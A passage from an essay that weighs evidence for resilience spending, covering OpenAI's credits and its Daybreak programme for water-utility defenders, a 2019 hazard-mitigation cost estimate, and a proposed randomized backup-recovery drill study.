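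Results are harder to find. On 1 October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on resilience. OpenAI's commercial side has reported something closer to a result. After attacks on American water systems, it offered utilities and states up to $1 million in credits and technical help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the teams found weaknesses, patched them and confirmed the fixes while the water systems kept running.

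OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September 2026, expands this to $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support. Help Net Security describes the money as credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The credit could still help a small water company, but the amount used would measure OpenAI's sales as much as safety. The water project is also evidence for prevention, since an attacker can no longer use a patched weakness.

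Older fields have better evidence, but it also mostly concerns prevention. The US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that each dollar of federal grants for reducing damage from natural hazards saves about six dollars. Much of that money went to work such as strengthening buildings or moving people out of flood plains, so the estimate is of little help in judging the value of being able to recover quickly afterwards.

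The OpenAI Foundation could produce more direct evidence fairly cheaply. It could pay 100 small utilities to practise restoring their systems from backups, choose at random which 50 start a year before the others, and run a surprise drill at all 100 before the second group begins. The difference in recovery times between the groups would show how much the first year of practice had sped up recovery.
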